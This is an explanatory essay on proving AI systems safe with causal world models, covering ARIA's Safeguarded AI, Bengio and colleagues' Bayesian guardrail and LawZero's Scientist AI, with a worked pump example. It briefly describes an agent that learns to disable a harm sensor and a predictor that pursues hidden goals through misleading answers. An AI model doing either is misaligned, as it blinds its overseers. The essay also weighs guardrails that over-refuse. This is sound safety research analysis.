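Zou (2026) argues in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that safety claims require causal reasoning as well as prediction. Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* world models with explicit causal dependencies and safety constraints that people can read and machines can check. An engineer can then see which assumptions a proof uses, but still needs evidence that they are true.

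### The case for guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data is near the bottom. Learned distributions over causal models rank higher, followed by causal models that human experts have fully audited, and then by models that engineers have proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws. The higher levels draw on evidence from outside the system's own records, which is needed to predict the effects of a novel action.

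Physical laws are the best example, since a pump running in reverse obeys the same laws as one running forwards. The specification can also require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect knowledge of physics is not enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. Nor can anyone tell from the laws of fluid flow alone whether a particular pump has a cracked seal.

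A model can also be designed to cover the worst case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check every one. In an earlier example, throttling all 1,000 pumps led to 120 failures if the fitters kept greasing the worn ones and 160 if they stopped. A verifier that checks both cases can prove that at most 16% of the pumps will fail, without predicting what the fitters will do. The proof would fail only if they did something not on the list, such as reopening the valves by hand.

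Finally, people can inspect some models. An engineer who reads a causal graph can ask why it has no arrow from the direction of flow to the oil supply. Such an omission is much harder to notice in the weights of a neural network.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that proofs apply to formal descriptions and not to the physical world. When engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified part of the computer design that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, they proved properties of the design's logic, not of the landing. A buyer may also be unable to confirm that a machine matches the one described in the proof.

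Another objection is that some dangers are too complicated to model. Proponents hope to prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make a dangerous virus, but such a proof requires predicting what an unfamiliar sequence would do in a human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls the biology needed "wildly past the state of the art" and notes that the function of much human RNA is still unknown.

Some proponents reply that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify and need not verify everything that already exists. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, but using a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Writing assumptions down is worthwhile, but it does not make a doubtful one more likely to be true.

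They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. That reply is less convincing for accidents, because an agent can wreck a pump by reversing it without being able to predict the result.

### ARIA's change of direction

Dalrymple launched the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, a programme funded by the British research agency ARIA. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees.

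ARIA has since narrowed this plan. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because general models were improving faster than expected. It later cancelled a call for projects that would have applied the tools to physical systems. It now focuses on cybersecurity, where eight projects are sharing £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

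The effects of an unprecedented action are easier to predict in software than in a physical device such as a pump, because a program's code specifies its response even to inputs it has never received, and engineers have no equivalent for the pump. Even so, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

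In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan from May 2026, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind proofs as AI produces more of them. Ammann also suggests that verifiers may have to check scientific models with uncertain causal structure for consistency instead of correctness. That would be a much weaker guarantee for a new action, since models of all three original plants were consistent with the same records.

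### Weighing many world models

Engineers who do not trust any single world model can keep several and weight them by how well they explain the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail that does this and blocks an action if the estimated risk is too high. Each model starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates the odds between any two models after the data D arrive:

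    P(M₁ | D)   P(M₁)   P(D | M₁)
    ───────── = ───── × ─────────
    P(M₂ | D)   P(M₂)   P(D | M₂)

If both models give every possible set of observations the same probability, the last fraction is always 1, and the odds never change.

The two models of reversed flow from an earlier section agree about everything operators have ever done, but M₁ predicts that 1% of reversed pumps will fail and M₂ predicts 99%. Suppose their priors are 0.9 and 0.1. The average prediction is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99% = 10.8%, and it will still be 10.8% after another million records of pumps running forwards. If the priors were swapped, it would stay at 89.2%.

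Data can still eliminate other models. Suppose the priors were 0.45 for M₁, 0.05 for M₂ and 0.5 for a third model that the records soon rule out. The weights of M₁ and M₂ would rise to 0.9 and 0.1, but the odds between them would stay at nine to one. The records would therefore give no evidence about which of the two is right about reversed flow.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the weight of the true model approaches 1 as independent observations accumulate, provided that it has a positive prior and that every model predicts a different distribution of observations. M₁ and M₂ fail the last condition. The paper gives its own example, in which one model predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor works, no observation can change the odds between the two models. An agent that learned to disable the sensor would be safe according to the second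 model and dangerous according to the first.

### Averaging or assuming the worst

An average failure risk can hide the chance that many things will fail together. If an agent reverses 100 pumps, about 1 will fail if M₁ is right and about 99 if M₂ is right, even though the average risk of 10.8% gives an expected total of about 11. The chance of losing more than 20 pumps is therefore about 10%. It would be well under 1% if each pump failed independently with a probability of 10.8%.

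Bengio and colleagues also propose a worst-case rule. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total for that model and all those ranked above it. Its risk estimate is the highest risk that any of the kept models predicts. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true risk, even for an untried action.

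In the pump example, suppose M₂ is true and the engineers want 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. They need α below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The rule then keeps both models and gives a risk of 99%. If they had set α at 0.2, it would have dropped M₂ and given a risk of 1%. To choose α correctly, the engineers therefore need to know that the true model is on the list and that its prior is at least a certain value.

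Bengio and colleagues tested their rule in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which too high a reward caused an explosion. When the rule was strict (α close to 0), the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. Averaging prevented explosions when the permitted risk was low but not when it was higher.

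Even predicting rewards in this game was easier than predicting reversed flow, because the same hidden numbers determined the rewards of all ten actions, so trying one action gave evidence about the others. If a new action has no such connection to the actions already tried, someone can nearly always construct a model that fits the data and predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting excess of caution as an open problem.

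### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, is developing a guardrail of this kind called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety case for Scientist AI's central part, a predictor that approximates the Bayesian weights on many causal models. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. The surrounding system withholds an answer if the predicted risk of releasing it is too high.

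LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, the predictor is very unlikely to develop hidden goals and give misleading answers to pursue them. The paper states that this safety case does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents built on top of the predictor. The design is also unfinished, because the paper specifies what the conversion of training data must achieve but does not provide a complete algorithm for it.

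The paper measures safety against the Bayesian weights, not the truth, and leaves open whether the data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards. A perfectly honest predictor that started with the two pump models and the same priors would report a risk of 10.8%, whatever the true risk was.

The paper's causal assumptions do not close this gap. Among other things, the paper assumes that some candidate model is correct, that the data will eventually show everything that can be learned about it from observable variables, and that every future variable shares its mechanism with a past one. But one equation can govern flow in both directions while the records contain flow in only one, so the part of the equation that governs the other direction remains unknown.

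### Writing a guarantee for one action

A guarantee about a novel action should include its assumptions next to its number. For example, the water jackets for the sister plant have a predicted failure rate of 27.5%. Suppose the heating experiments behind that figure lasted a year, sampling error adds at most 3 percentage points, and the engineers allow for leaking jackets to ruin up to 5% of the pumps that would otherwise survive. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 30.5% + 0.05 × 69.5%, or about 34%.

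| Part of the guarantee | Water jackets at the sister plant |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Fitters attach this type of jacket to every pump, and all the pumps run at full speed for a year |
| Mechanisms assumed unchanged | Wear, maintenance, and how failure depends on wear and temperature |
| Source of each effect | Cooling from the bench test, failure rates from the heating experiments, wear from the sister plant's records |
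| Bound | At most 34% of pumps fail |
| Tests passed | The model correctly predicted failures in a held-out trial that cooled the bearings with fans |
| Untested remainder | Leaks over a full year, and whether fitters inspect pumps less often once jackets cover them |

The fan trial supports the link from temperature to failure, but it provides no evidence about leaks. The 5% allowance for leaks is a judgement, perhaps based on experience with jackets on other machines. The engineers can show how high the leak rate could be before the jackets become unacceptable. If the plant can tolerate a failure rate of 40%, leaks would have to ruin more than about 14% of the pumps that would otherwise survive.

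Doubt about the assumptions also limits how small a risk the engineers can claim. If the bound is b and the probability that some assumption is false is q, the overall risk could be as high as b + q(1 − b). For example, if a proof bounds the risk of an explosion at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model lacks an important pathway, the overall risk could still be about 1%. A more precise proof would barely lower that figure.

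For reversed flow, the engineers could specify the intervention but not the source of its effect, so the guarantee would have no useful bound.

### Choosing what to do without evidence

Suppose a pump is blocked and an agent proposes reversing its flow for an hour. Clearing it by hand would cost £2,000 in lost output, and a wrecked pump would cost £10,000. The plant has several options:

| Response | What the plant does | Main cost |
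|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Leaves the pump blocked | Lost output and any damage from the blockage |
| Substitute a familiar action | Stops the pump and has fitters clear it by hand | £2,000 |
| Use variables with known effects | Flushes water backwards through the stopped pump, at a pressure engineers have tested on its seals | The tests, and the risk of an unknown pathway |
| Run a limited trial | Reverses a spare pump first | Delay, and perhaps the spare pump |
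| Accept a stated risk | Reverses the blocked pump | £10,000 if it fails, or more if the models omit a hazard |

Refusing an action is safe only if the plant can safely do without it. In Bengio and colleagues' game, play ended when the guardrail rejected every action, but a plant with a blocked cooling line may overheat if nothing is done. Dalrymple and colleagues want self-driving cars to monitor whether the model's assumptions still hold and to switch to a backup if they do not. There must also be evidence that the backup will work in those circumstances.

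A trial can help distinguish between the models, which the ordinary records could not do. If engineers reverse one spare pump for an hour and it survives, the odds in favour of M₁ rise from 9:1 to 891:1, and the average predicted risk falls from 10.8% to 1.1%. If the pump fails, the average rises to 90.8%.

The value of this information depends on how often the plant will use it. Clearing 50 blocked pumps by hand would cost £100,000. Reversing them all immediately would cost £54,000 on average, with a 10% chance of losing nearly all of them. Reversing a spare pump first, and clearing the rest by hand if it fails, would cost about £17,000 on average. These figures assume that one of the two models is right.

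For a single blocked pump, the expected loss from reversing it is £1,080 under the average risk and £9,900 under the worst-case rule, so averaging favours reversing the pump and the worst-case rule favours clearing it by hand. Averaging would also favour clearing by hand if the prior on M₂ were 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the plant cannot tell from its records which prior is better. Anyone who accepts the risk should therefore know where the prior came from.

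The owner can reasonably risk a £10,000 pump, but if a failure could injure the fitters, the owner would be accepting a risk on their behalf. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally set the limits on such risks through collective deliberation.
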